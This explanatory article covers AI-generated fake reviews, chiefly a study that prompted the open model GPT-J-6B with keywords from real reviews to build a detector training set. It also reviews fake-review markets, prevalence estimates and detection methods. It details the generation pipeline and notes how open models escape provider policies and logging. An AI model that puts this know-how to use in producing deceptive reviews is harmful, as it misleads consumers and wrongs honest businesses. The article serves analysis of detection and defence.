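# Fake reviews generated from keywords with open language models

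## Fake reviews and the language models that can write them

A fake review is one that does not reflect a real experience of the product or service. Most fake reviews are favourable, and sellers post or buy them to raise their own ratings, though some attack a competitor instead. People have long written these reviews, but language models, programs that produce fluent text on request, can now write them too. In *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning*, Tukmacheva, Oseledets and Frolov (2023) gave keywords from real reviews to GPT-J-6B, a language model that anyone can download, to generate new reviews in bulk. They needed the fakes to train and test a detector, a program that labels a review as genuine or generated.

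### Authorship and honesty

The definition in Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), a study for the British government, has a second condition, that the review must be designed to mislead consumers. Neither condition depends on whether a person or a program wrote the review. A review written by either may or may not have a real experience behind it, so four combinations are possible.

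| | Honest | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written** | A buyer types that a kettle boils fast but its lid sticks. | A shopper gives headphones five stars because the seller has promised a refund for doing so. |
| **AI-written** | A hotel guest who writes little English notes what went well and badly, and has a chatbot turn the notes into a paragraph. | A business has a chatbot write praise and posts it under its customers' names. |

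The last example is from Singapore, where a car-detailing firm admitted to posting fake five-star reviews over two years, according to *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), a release from CCCS, the country's competition and consumer regulator. The firm used real customers' names, number plates and car photographs without their consent, and used ChatGPT to tailor each review to the service the customer had received. Many of the details may have been right, since the cars had been in the workshop, but the reviews were fake because the customers had never given those opinions.

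A fake-review operation can also use both people and programs. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that, in a later case, the same regulator alleged that one provider had supplied about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews and with reviewers it paid through the messaging service Telegram. A platform that checked only whether a human was behind each account could miss such an operation.

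### Why people buy reviews, and how

Online shoppers cannot handle goods before buying them, so they rely on reviews. Reviews weigh strongly in the decisions of around 70% of consumers, according to surveys that Osborne (2026) cites in *Five Stars Only*, written for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project. The best evidence that fake reviews increase sales comes from Amazon. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, collected data by hand from the private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, then followed the products on Amazon. They used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of fake reviews from other causes, and found a large effect on sales. Ratings rose only briefly. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products, which suggests that the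 sellers who bought reviews mainly had poor products. A George Mason University study described in Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) also suggests that fake praise can damage a business's reputation and its customers' trust.

The quality of the writing matters too. Alma Economics built a mock shopping site on which 4,818 people in the UK each chose one of three similar products with the same price and star rating. For some groups, the researchers had written a fifth of one product's reviews themselves. Well-written fakes made participants 3.1% more likely to choose that product, and 9.2% more likely where it cost over £80. Crude fakes made them 5.3% less likely to choose it. Participants weren't spending their own money, so the exact sizes deserve some caution, but the results suggest that fake reviews help a seller only when they are well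 written, and language models can produce fluent text cheaply.

Sellers who buy fake reviews on Amazon usually pay by refunding the reviewer's purchase. According to *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), the reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price, the fee and the sales tax through PayPal, sometimes adding a commission. Because the purchase is real, the review can pass as verified, meaning that the platform has linked it to a confirmed purchase or experience. With an "incentivized" review, by contrast, the seller offers a free or discounted product, the reviewer discloses the deal, and the rating need not be five stars.

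Other sellers go through a broker. For *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, the British consumer organisation Which? invented a company and bought reviews for it. Prices in the trade started at £4, and the broker Which? used claimed to have created nearly 16,000 reviews for 570 customers. The 19 profiles that praised the invented company on Facebook had also reviewed 168 other businesses in common. Which? also met a sole trader whose rating had dropped overnight from five stars to below three after 11 malicious reviews, some from the same profiles. In a 2023 press release, *Facebook still infiltrated by soon to be illegal fake review factories*, Which? counted 14 Facebook groups trading in reviews for Amazon, Google and Trustpilot, with more than 62,000 members between them.

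More recent prices from Singapore are lower still. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) reports that six businesses, including a law firm and a funeral home, had commissioned fake reviews from two suppliers. *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) reports listings at S$1 to S$2 a review. These prices have to cover the account and the posting as well as the writing, and a language model removes only the cost of the writing.

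### How many reviews are fake

Nobody knows precisely what share of online reviews are fake. The most fully documented estimate, by Alma Economics, is 11% to 15% in three product categories: consumer electronics, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. Its researchers trained a classifier on the Facebook data of He and colleagues and ran it on about 1.8 million Amazon reviews. The predicted share of fakes was 11.1% to 12.9%, depending on the category. The estimate reaches 15% only when it includes eight smaller platforms.

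Each step of the estimate has a weakness. The Amazon reviews end in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so the estimate cannot reflect any change caused by chatbots. The training data show which products had sellers who bought reviews, but not which reviews they bought, so an honest review of such a product counts as fake. Alma Economics calls its own results for the eight smaller platforms "suggestive". Its text puts their share of fakes at 25% to 35%, but its table of the same results ranges from 32.5% to 46.1%.

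Other figures are weaker. Alma Economics also cites an estimate of 31% from the review-checking service Fakespot, at least double its own. The most widely repeated figure is $152 billion a year. World Economic Forum's *Fake online reviews cost $152 billion a year* (2021) gives it as the direct influence of fake reviews on global online spending, alongside a forecast that reviews of all kinds would influence $3.8 trillion of spending that year. Tukmacheva and colleagues repeat the $152 billion alongside a claim that almost 4% of online reviews are dishonest, and describe it as a cost to the revenues of online marketplaces. Four per cent of $3.8 trillion is exactly $152 billion, so the figure appears to come from multiplying the two. That calculation would be right only if every review, fake or genuine, influenced the same amount of spending, and even then it would measure spending influenced,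 not revenue lost.

Surveys do not settle how common fake reviews are, because shoppers can seldom confirm their suspicions. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports research from Capital One in which 82% of consumers said they had encountered a fake review in the past year, and a poll for the marketing company Omnisend in which 84% of Americans said they trust product reviews. The available evidence suggests that fakes are common enough to matter, but the true share could be several times higher or lower than any one published number.

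### How a language model produces a review

GPT-J-6B is an autoregressive language model, which means it writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and predicts each token from those before it. Given the opening "The room was clean and the staff were", the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, which might be 35% for "friendly", 20% for "helpful" and 1% for "rude". The program picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the sentence, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a complete review is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens. To train the model, developers run it on a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that came next in the text receives a higher probability.

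This procedure produces sentences that resemble typical reviews, without checking them against an actual hotel. An AI-written review is honest only if a person with real experience supplied the facts and the text keeps to them.

The two common ways to make a general model produce a particular kind of text are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower collection, for instance a hundred thousand restaurant reviews, and changes the weights so that the model tends towards that kind of text whatever the input. It takes a suitable data set, computing time and some skill. Prompting leaves the weights alone and guides the model through instructions or examples in the input. A query-answer prompt contains several questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Because the model continues patterns, it tends to produce an answer of the same type. Tukmacheva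 and colleagues chose prompting, with keywords as the questions and reviews as the answers, and stress that they needed no additional training. For defenders this matters more than the choice of model, because an attacker can skip the preparation that fine-tuning requires and needs very little beyond a few real reviews, which every review site displays publicly.

### What changes when the model is open

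When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the trained model files to itself and offered access through an API, which lets other people's software send text to the company's computers and receive the model's output (InfoQ, 2021). A provider that offers access this way can forbid fake reviews in its usage policy, refuse requests that break the policy, keep logs that an investigator may later ask to see, and close the customer's account.

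An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. When users run it on their own machines, no provider can enforce a policy, log what they generate, or close their accounts. If they rent the model from a hosting company instead, some of this control returns, because the company has its own customers and records. Anyone who wants the generated text to influence buyers still has to post it from an account on a platform, which can see what is posted.

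GPT-J-6B was an early and prominent model of this kind. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3 in the open, released it on 9 June 2021 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to noze's *GPT-NeoX and GPT-J*. It has six billion parameters. It was trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and EleutherAI's *GPT-J* describes it as an English model and as the largest publicly available GPT-3-style model at its release. It is a separate model from GPT-3 with a similar design, although Tukmacheva and colleagues call it an open-source version of GPT-3. The full GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many. VentureBeat reported in the week of the release that the developers claimed GPT-J-6B was nearly on par with a GPT-3 model of equal size.

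By the end of 2026, GPT-J-6B is outdated, and the best open models, most of them Chinese, are months behind the strongest commercial systems. Free software today can therefore write at least as well as GPT-J-6B could in 2023.

### How to read a detector's score

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy, the share of reviews that it labels correctly. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would reach. Tukmacheva and colleagues mixed their generated reviews with an equal number of real ones, so guessing would score about 50%, and an accuracy of 60% is only a small improvement. The baseline changes when the collection is unbalanced. If 12% of a site's reviews are fake, a program that labels every review genuine is 88% accurate even though it detects none of the fakes.

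Very high scores need the same scrutiny. The classifier behind the 11% to 15% estimate reached 99.998% accuracy on Amazon reviews that Alma Economics had held back from training, while a simpler method reached 83%. The classifier probably scored so high because the researchers split the data by review, even though the labels and features both describe products. Reviews of the same product could therefore appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier only had to recognise products from its training data.

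Detectors also produce false positives, which are genuine reviews wrongly flagged as fake. Suppose a detector correctly classifies about 90% of fake reviews and 90% of genuine ones, and a site holds 10,000 reviews, of which 1,200 are fake. The detector catches 1,080 of the fakes but also flags 880 genuine reviews, so 45% of the reviews it flags are genuine. If only 400 of the 10,000 are fake, that share rises to 73%, even though the detector is just as accurate. The difference comes from the prevalence of fake reviews, which nobody has measured well.

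A detector of machine-written text can misjudge whether a review is fake without lowering its accuracy score. If a hotel guest uses a chatbot to tidy up a few honest notes, flagging the result counts as correct, although the platform loses a genuine review. Passing a five-star review that a shopper wrote in exchange for a refund also counts as correct, although the review is fake.

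## How the GPT-J-6B study turned keywords into reviews

Tukmacheva and colleagues needed thousands of generated reviews that resembled real ones to train their detector, so they simulated an attacker who has a copy of a site's public reviews and free use of GPT-J-6B. They cleaned the real reviews, extracted keywords, selected some of them, replaced the selected words with synonyms or antonyms, and put the result into a query-answer prompt for the model. They then attached a user profile to each generated text and mixed the texts with real reviews.

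### The source reviews

The real reviews are Google users' opinions of local businesses, such as restaurants, hotels, beauty salons and hospitals, not products. In *Recommender Systems Datasets*, McAuley counts 11,453,845 reviews of about 3.1 million businesses in the collection. Tukmacheva and colleagues chose it because their detector also uses user metadata (facts about the reviewer's account, such as country, education or occupation), and they knew of no other open collection with both texts and metadata. They warn that their results may not carry over to other platforms. Product reviews may well differ, because a camera review has to match features that any reader can look up, while a haircut review mostly describes one customer's visit.

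The collection is also multilingual. McAuley's sample entry is a four-word café review in Vietnamese. GPT-J-6B is an English model and, according to its documentation, *GPT-J 6B*, is unsuitable for generating text in other languages. The seven steps include no language filter, so some prompts may have contained reviews that the model could not imitate well.

In the cleaning step, the researchers removed stray symbols and stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "was" and "and" that reveal little about a review's subject. Removing them makes keywords easier to extract, but it is unclear whether the researchers later showed GPT-J-6B the original reviews or the cleaned ones. A model that imitates examples without stop words will tend to leave them out too, and its reviews will sound clipped and ungrammatical. The paper prints none of the generated reviews, so readers cannot check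 whether this happened.

### How TextRank picks the keywords

TextRank ranks the words in a text by their links to nearby words. In *TextRank* (2004), Mihalcea and Tarau adapted it from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A page has a high PageRank score if other high-scoring pages link to it, and TextRank applies the same rule to words. Tukmacheva and colleagues split each review into sentences and linked any two words within a window of four. They considered only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

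The score of a word *w* is

S(*w*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × Σ S(*v*) / L(*v*)

where the sum runs over every word *v* that has a link to *w*, and L(*v*) is the number of links that *v* has. Each word therefore divides its score equally among its neighbours. The damping factor *d* is 0.85. In PageRank it stands for the probability that someone browsing the web follows a link from the current page instead of jumping to a random page. Tukmacheva and colleagues describe it as a setting for pages with no outgoing links, but they use the usual value and formula, so the scores are the same.

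Suppose a review consists of two sentences, "The staff were friendly" and "The staff helped". Without the stop words, "staff" (A) has links to "friendly" (B) and "helped" (C), but B and C have no link to each other because they are in different sentences. B and C each pass their whole score to A, and A passes half of its score to each of them:

S(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × (S(B) + S(C))

S(B) = S(C) = 0.15 + 0.85 × S(A) / 2

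The solution is about 1.46 for A and 0.77 each for B and C, so "staff" is the top keyword. A program usually finds the solution by giving every word a score of 1 and then applying the formula repeatedly, each time using the scores from the previous pass. Here the first pass gives 1.85 for A and 0.575 for the others, the second gives 1.13 and 0.94, and the changes get smaller with each later pass.

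Counting words would also have put "staff" first, since it is the only word that occurs twice, but counting and TextRank often give different results on longer texts. Mihalcea and Tarau illustrate TextRank with the abstract of a mathematics paper, where "systems" is the most frequent word, appearing four times, but "numbers" has the highest TextRank score.

The extraction step probably required little new programming. In *TextRank for Keyword Extraction*, the programmer fabriziomiano shares a short script on the code-hosting site GitHub that has almost the same name as the study's algorithm and the same damping factor, window and number of keywords. The script stops too early because it checks only whether the sum of all the scores has changed, and that sum settles on the first pass while individual scores are still changing (in the example above, the sum is always 3). It runs for two passes,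 whereas Mihalcea and Tarau usually needed 20 to 30. If the researchers used the script unaltered, some of their keywords may have been in the wrong order. That would hardly affect the generated reviews, because the keywords in the prompt only have to be plausible.

The settings also differ from those that worked best in the original tests. Mihalcea and Tarau ran TextRank on 500 abstracts and compared its keywords with those of professional indexers. With a window of two words, 31.2% of its keywords matched, compared with 28.2% for windows of three or five words. Results were best when they admitted only nouns and adjectives. But a verb like "recommend" or an adverb like "slowly" can express the opinion in a review, even though such words are of little use in an index of scientific papers.

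Tukmacheva and colleagues kept the ten highest-ranking words of each review. The ranking has almost no effect on a short review. In a single sentence with four eligible words, each word is within range of the others, so all four score exactly 1. If a review has ten or fewer different eligible words, all of them become keywords, so the list contains nearly everything the customer wrote about.

### From four reviews to one prompt

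The researchers shuffled the reviews, grouped them by business category and took four at a time. They then combined a random quarter of the keywords from each of the four. With ten keywords per review, a quarter is two or three words, so the combined list has about ten words and looks like the list for a single review.

The keywords from four restaurant reviews might include "pasta", "waiter", "parking" and "birthday", and a review generated from them would describe a meal that nobody had eaten. The procedure does not require the four reviews to be about the same business. This is acceptable in a data set for training a detector, but it would be a serious weakness in a real attack, because a fake review of a sushi bar could praise its pasta and puzzle regular customers.

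The query-answer prompt gives the four real reviews and their keywords as worked examples, followed by the new list of keywords. The examples replace instructions. According to *GPT-J 6B*, the model will not respond to a request as ChatGPT does, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT further to follow instructions and EleutherAI did not train GPT-J-6B this way. The model can process at most 2,048 tokens at once, so the four examples, their keywords and the new review must all fit within that limit.

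### Copying from the examples

The researchers replaced the selected keywords before prompting the model because GPT models seemed sensitive to words from earlier queries. When the model received keywords it had already seen next to an example review, it tended to return that review. Tukmacheva and colleagues mention this observation but do not report how often it happened.

Other research makes the observation plausible. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes components of language models, called induction heads, that complete patterns from earlier in the prompt. If token B followed token A before, induction heads make B more likely when A appears again. A list of keywords followed by a review is a pattern of this kind. Repeating the keywords makes the review's opening words more likely, and each copied word makes the next word of the original more likely.

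In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) measured copying in GPT-J-6B itself, though in a simpler task. The model had to label customer reviews as positive or negative, and one example in the prompt was identical to the review in question. GPT-J-6B repeated that example's label 82.3% of the time. Some of this agreement would have occurred without copying, because the label was often correct. But when the researchers gave the identical example the wrong label, the model still repeated it 73.9% of the time, even though it labelled 84.4% of the reviews in the same collection correctly when given ordinary examples.

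Lyu and colleagues also used synonyms as a remedy. They labelled the examples "good" or "bad" but had the model choose between "great" and "terrible", so that it could not simply repeat a label. They also chose examples that were less similar to the review being labelled. Together, the two changes raised GPT-J-6B's average accuracy on six data sets from 58.5% to 65.8%. This supports the reasoning behind Tukmacheva and colleagues' synonym step only indirectly, because Lyu and colleagues replaced the answers rather than words in the query and had the model choose a label rather than write a paragraph.

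Synonyms may also have led the model to paraphrase the examples instead of writing new reviews. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models have separate components for copying exact tokens and for copying meanings. When they disabled 32 of the exact-copying components in Llama-2-7b, an open model slightly larger than GPT-J-6B, it reworded sentences instead of repeating them word for word, and kept most of the meaning. Replacing "friendly" with "welcoming" in a keyword list could have a similar effect, since the meaning would still match the example but the exact word would not. Feucht and colleagues did not test GPT-J-6B, and their results for exact copying were less clear in Pythia-6.9b, another EleutherAI model of about the same size.

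The choice of examples can also encourage copying. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on prompts with examples closely resembling the new question copied more blindly than models fine-tuned with contrasting examples. GPT-J-6B received no such training in the keyword study, but its four examples all came from the same business category, and the new keywords came from those examples.

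This tendency helps review sites detect fakes. The attacker's examples are public reviews, so the site that published them can compare each new review with the originals. A long run of identical words is strong evidence of copying. Paraphrases are harder to find because the site has to compare meanings as well as words. Comparing meanings also produces more false positives, since honest customers of the same café often praise the same things in similar terms. Both comparisons work only for source reviews that the site can search, and they are less useful against newer chatbots, which can write a review without examples to copy.

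Copying also affects what the study can show about GPT-J-6B's writing. Tukmacheva and colleagues conclude that the generated reviews are very similar to real ones, because a detector that used only the text did no better than chance. They also suggest that the model may have produced "overfitted" reviews, meaning texts too close to the real reviews in its training data. The model could also have copied from the four examples in each prompt. If many of the generated texts were near-copies, the detector had to separate real reviews from real reviews with a few words changed, and its failure would reveal little about how well the model writes. Measuring how much of each generated text also appears in its four examples would help settle the question, but the researchers report no such measurement.

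### What the antonyms do to the sentiment

Tukmacheva and colleagues changed the selected keywords to antonyms with a probability of 0.5, but their wording does not make clear whether they decided separately for each word or once for the whole list. They added this step partly because attackers want reviews with a particular sentiment, and partly to add some variety in case all four source reviews were positive or all were negative.

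Suppose each opinion word in a list had an equal chance of keeping its sentiment or switching to the opposite, decided separately for each word. A list with the four opinion words "friendly", "clean", "fast" and "delicious" would then have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely outcomes.

| Words switched | Outcomes out of 16 | Sentiment of the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | All positive |
| One | 4 | Three positive, one negative |
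| Two | 6 | Two positive, two negative |
| Three | 4 | One positive, three negative |
| Four | 1 | All negative |

Only 2 of the 16 outcomes are uniform (all positive or all negative), so seven in eight lists have mixed sentiment. An attacker who wants only praise gets it once in 16 attempts on average. These odds are the same if the four original words are mixed, because exactly one set of switches still makes them all positive and one makes them all negative. With *k* opinion words, the probability of a uniform list is 2 / 2^*k*, or 1 in 16 for five words and 1 in 32 for six.

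If the researchers instead made one random choice for the whole list, four positive words would either all stay positive or all become negative, with equal probability. If the source reviews disagreed with each other, switching every word would still leave the list mixed. Either version gives a training set the variety that the researchers wanted, but neither lets an attacker control the sentiment, which is why an earlier project, *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), used a classifier to filter its output by sentiment.

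Both calculations assume that every opinion word has an antonym, but many have none. Tukmacheva and colleagues do not name the thesaurus they used, but WordNet, a large electronic dictionary that researchers often use for such tasks, illustrates the problem. WordNet's *wnstats* lists about 155,000 entries, while *english antonyms*, a list of opposites drawn from a slightly later version, has 3,627 rows. Most entries are nouns, which seldom have an opposite, and the common adjectives in reviews are probably better covered. Even so, *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) found that WordNet failed to list as antonyms more than 90% of the contrasting word pairs taken from vocabulary questions in the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

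Missing antonyms bias the list towards the sentiment of the original reviews. If only two of the four positive words have an antonym and each switches independently, the list stays entirely positive one time in four and can never become entirely negative. The researchers say they used synonyms where these existed. A word with neither a synonym nor an antonym presumably stayed unchanged, which they wanted to avoid because of the copying.

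Even successfully replacing a keyword with its opposite may not reverse the review's opinion. Mohammad and colleagues list several kinds of opposites, including pairs such as "husband" and "wife" or "buy" and "sell". Changing "husband" to "wife" doesn't affect the opinion of the food. Changing "hot" to "cold" turns praise into a complaint in a review of soup, but a complaint into praise in a review of beer. The effect of a keyword also depends on how the model uses it, since "rude" can appear in a sentence saying that the staff were never rude. The sentiment of the keywords is therefore only a rough guide to the sentiment of the finished review, which the researchers do not report testing.

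### The finished data set

The procedure produced about 14,000 generated reviews. If each group of four real reviews yielded one text, the researchers used about 56,000 real reviews, roughly 0.5% of the Google collection, so they could have generated many more.

In the sixth step, the researchers took user attributes from real accounts and randomly assigned them to the generated texts. They assumed that attackers do not know how these attributes are distributed among a platform's real users and would fill in their profiles arbitrarily. A text about a nail salon could therefore get the profile of a retired engineer in another country. In the seventh step, they added the real reviews with their true attributes. This brought the collection to about 28,000 reviews, which they suggest may have been too few to train their detector well.

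The experiments test only whether a detector can separate the generated reviews from the real ones. The researchers did not ask people to rate how convincing the texts were or check whether the reviews' statements fitted any actual business. The seven steps also do not assign a star rating, which is what changes a business's average. Because the attack was simulated, it provides no evidence of whether the reviews would have passed a platform's checks or influenced a customer.

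The errors could be frequent. *GPT-J 6B* tells users never to depend on the model for factual accuracy, because the most probable next token is often not the one that makes the text accurate. It also recommends having a person select or filter the output before publishing it. An attacker who followed that advice would need about 233 hours, or nearly six working weeks, to check 14,000 reviews at one minute each.

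## How well the GPT-J-6B reviews could be detected

Tukmacheva and colleagues tested two detectors on their 14,000 generated reviews and 14,000 real ones. The first compared each text with the reviewer's metadata and labelled 60% of the reviews correctly. The second, a retrained version of the earlier detector fakeRoBERTa, used only the text and scored 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that the generated reviews are very similar to real ones and that metadata helps to separate them. Neither conclusion is well supported, because the text detector probably failed to train and the metadata detector had other clues besides metadata.

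### Checking whether a review fits its author

The metadata detector assumes that people with similar backgrounds tend to have similar preferences, so a genuine review should fit the person who wrote it. Tukmacheva and colleagues also assume that attackers fill in their profiles at random, in which case a fake review would have no such connection with its profile. The researchers adapted the idea from a method that Aktukmak, Yilmaz and Uysal published in 2019 for detecting attacks on star ratings.

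One advantage of the check is that it works on an account's first review. Many other methods look for suspicious behaviour over time, such as a burst of extreme ratings, so they need a history that a new account doesn't have.

Besides the text, the detector uses twelve features of each review. Nine concern the reviewer: country, degree, field of study, profession, whether they are unemployed, whether they are retired, how many places they have lived, how many places they have studied, and how many previous jobs they have had. The other three are the category of the business, the length of the review and the number of different words in it.

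### The two-branch network

To compare a paragraph with a job title, the detector first turns both into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It processes the text with multilingual BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages. BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and the detector averages these vectors over the whole review. One branch of a neural network converts this average into a new vector, and a second branch converts the twelve features into another. The detector then measures the straight-line distance *D* between the two outputs. It labels the review genuine if *D* is below 0.5 and fake otherwise.

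The network has to learn which texts and profiles belong close together. Tukmacheva and colleagues trained it with a contrastive loss, a penalty that is high when a genuine pair (a text with its own author's profile) is far apart or a fake pair is close together:

Genuine pair: loss = ½ × *D*²

Fake pair: loss = ½ × max(0, *m* − *D*)²

The margin *m* is the distance at which a fake pair is far enough apart. Beyond it the loss is zero, so training concentrates on the fake pairs that are still too close and leaves the distant ones alone. With a margin of 1, the losses at three distances are:

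| Distance | Loss if the pair is genuine | Loss if the pair is fake | Detector's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.32 | Genuine |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.02 | Fake |
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 0 | Fake |

At a distance of 0.8, the loss for a genuine pair is 16 times the loss for a fake one. Training therefore pulls the two outputs strongly together if the profile really belongs to the author.

The researchers do not state the margin they used, which affects how to interpret their accuracy. The two losses are equal at half the margin, so 0.5 is the natural dividing line only if the margin is 1. With a margin of 2, the natural line would be 1, and a threshold of 0.5 would probably flag many genuine reviews, so the accuracy would understate what the network had learned.

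### The scores

Tukmacheva and colleagues trained each detector on 80% of the reviews and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. They built a second collection of 496,320 human-written reviews and paired half of them with another user's metadata to represent dishonest human reviewers.

| Task | Detector | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
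| Real or GPT-J-6B reviews | Metadata detector | 62% | 60% | 22,393.25 | 22,466.42 |
| Real or GPT-J-6B reviews | Retrained fakeRoBERTa | 49% | 50% | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Human reviews with own or swapped metadata | Metadata detector | 73% | 66% | 1,213.82 | 1,112.41 |

The 60% score is too high to be due to chance. A detector that guessed at random on the 5,600 validation reviews would score between about 48.7% and 51.3% in 19 tests out of 20.

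The two detectors' losses are on different scales, so they cannot be compared. The metadata detector's losses are also hard to interpret on their own. The formula in the paper adds up the loss of every pair, but the training and validation totals are nearly equal in both experiments, even though the training set has four times as many pairs. The figures are more likely to be averages over batches, the groups of reviews that a network processes together, and the researchers do not give the batch size. The loss was 18 times higher on the GPT-J-6B reviews than on the human ones, but without the batch sizes we can infer little about how much harder the task was.

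### Why the text detector probably failed to train

fakeRoBERTa, an earlier detector, is a version of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, fine-tuned to separate real reviews from GPT-2's. It reached 96% accuracy. Tukmacheva and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa in the same way on their GPT-J-6B reviews for five epochs, or passes through the training data. Their detector reached only 50% accuracy, but the reported losses suggest that this was not because the generated reviews were realistic.

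A detector of this kind gives each review a probability of being fake. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. A detector that always gave a probability of 50% would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The retrained fakeRoBERTa did worse than this, with a loss of 1.01 in training and 0.96 in validation.

This comparison assumes that the figures are averages per review and use natural logarithms. The paper's formula is a sum, but coin-flip guesses would give a sum of about 15,500 over the 22,400 training reviews, so 1.01 can hardly be the total. Standard training software uses natural logarithms. If the paper used base 2 instead, the coin-flip loss would be exactly 1 and the figures would match chance.

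A detector can be right half the time and still have a loss above 0.693 if it is confident when it is wrong. For example, a detector that labels every review fake with 84% confidence has a loss of 0.17 on each generated review and 1.83 on each real one. Its accuracy is 50% and its average loss is 1.00, close to the reported figures. Fine-tuning sometimes produces a model that gives the same answer every time, for instance when each adjustment to the model is too large. The researchers do not report how many reviews the detector labelled fake, which would show whether this happened.

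The detector's training accuracy supports the same conclusion, as it was still 49% after five epochs. If the real and generated reviews were indistinguishable, accuracy on new reviews would stay near 50%, but accuracy on the training reviews should start to rise as the model memorised some of them. Even the smaller version of RoBERTa has about 125 million parameters, plenty for memorising short texts. The prompting method may have produced near-copies of real reviews, which could explain a poor validation score but do not easily explain a failure to learn the training data.

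The collection's small size probably doesn't explain the failure either, because other researchers have trained accurate detectors of GPT-J-6B text on far fewer examples.

### Other detectors on GPT-J-6B text

The closest comparison is *MAGE* (2023), a large test of detectors on ten collections of human writing, including Yelp reviews. In one experiment, *MAGE* had GPT-J-6B continue the first 30 words of each human text, then trained a separate detector for each collection, with at most about 1,000 generated texts each. Longformer, a language model similar to RoBERTa and also trained for five epochs, correctly labelled an average of 96.6% of texts across the ten collections. FastText, a much simpler classifier that used only pairs of neighbouring words, averaged 94.5%. The scores for Yelp reviews alone may have been lower. Even so, if word pairs are enough to identify most GPT-J-6B text,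 a working RoBERTa detector should do much better than chance.

Other detectors need no training on examples of generated text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a particular model wrote a text by using that model to calculate how probable the text is. The method then makes about 100 versions of the text, each with around 15% of the words replaced, and compares their probabilities with the original's. The probability usually drops if the model wrote the text, because models tend to generate words to which they assign a high probability, but it doesn't drop consistently if a person wrote it.

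They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen generated text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On text from GPT-J-6B, DetectGPT scored 0.97 for news, 0.90 for Wikipedia passages and 0.97 for stories.

DetectGPT is slow because the model has to score every altered version of a text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead compares each word with alternatives that a model predicts at the same point, which makes detection about 340 times faster. On the same GPT-J-6B texts, its average AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.935 for DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT still reached 0.959 when GPT-Neo, a smaller open model, did the scoring, but GPT-J-6B itself supplied the alternative words, which made that test easier than it sounds.

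These methods are easier to use against open models, because a platform can download GPT-J-6B as easily as an attacker can and use it to score suspicious reviews. The makers of closed models may not reveal the probabilities the calculation requires. Even when an attacker uses an open model, the platform has to guess which one or find a substitute that behaves similarly.

Short texts are harder to classify, and many reviews are only a sentence or two long. In *SeqXGPT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on single sentences from GPT-J-6B, using macro-F1, which averages performance on the two labels. DetectGPT scored only 51.9 out of 100. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 82.4 but wrongly flagged 38% of the human sentences. The researchers' own detector, which uses the probabilities that several open models assign to each word, scored 95.4. The human sentences always came from the opening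 of a document and the generated ones from later on, so the trained detectors may have partly learned to recognise openings.

None of these studies used prompts with keywords and four example reviews. Such prompts push the model towards the vocabulary and style of real reviews, so the texts are probably harder to detect than continuations of news articles or stories. But a fall from about 95% to exactly 50% would be surprising, and more recent work on the same kind of review makes it less plausible. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* fine-tuned RoBERTa on 78,000 reviews of Google services and businesses, generated by six language models. The fine-tuned model achieved an F1 score of 99.98% on held-out texts of the same kind.

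Detectors seldom score this well on unfamiliar material. In *MAGE*, a Longformer detector trained on all the models correctly labelled 90.5% of texts from familiar collections but only 68.4% from an unseen collection. Most of its errors were false positives, and it flagged 62% of the human texts in the unfamiliar collections. Adjusting the threshold with a handful of texts from each collection raised the overall figure to 81.8%, so a platform may need only a few examples of its own to correct much of the problem. Agrahari, Kumar and Sanasam (2025) also found in *Can You Really Trust That Review?* that detectors generalise poorly when their training reviews cover few subjects and come from few models.

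The results for GPT-J-6B are now mainly of historical interest, because detectors like DetectGPT do much worse on newer models. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.82 for Fast-DetectGPT on news text from six later models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. DetectGPT had the highest AUROC of the detectors compared on the 32,000 texts in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026), but it was only 0.742.

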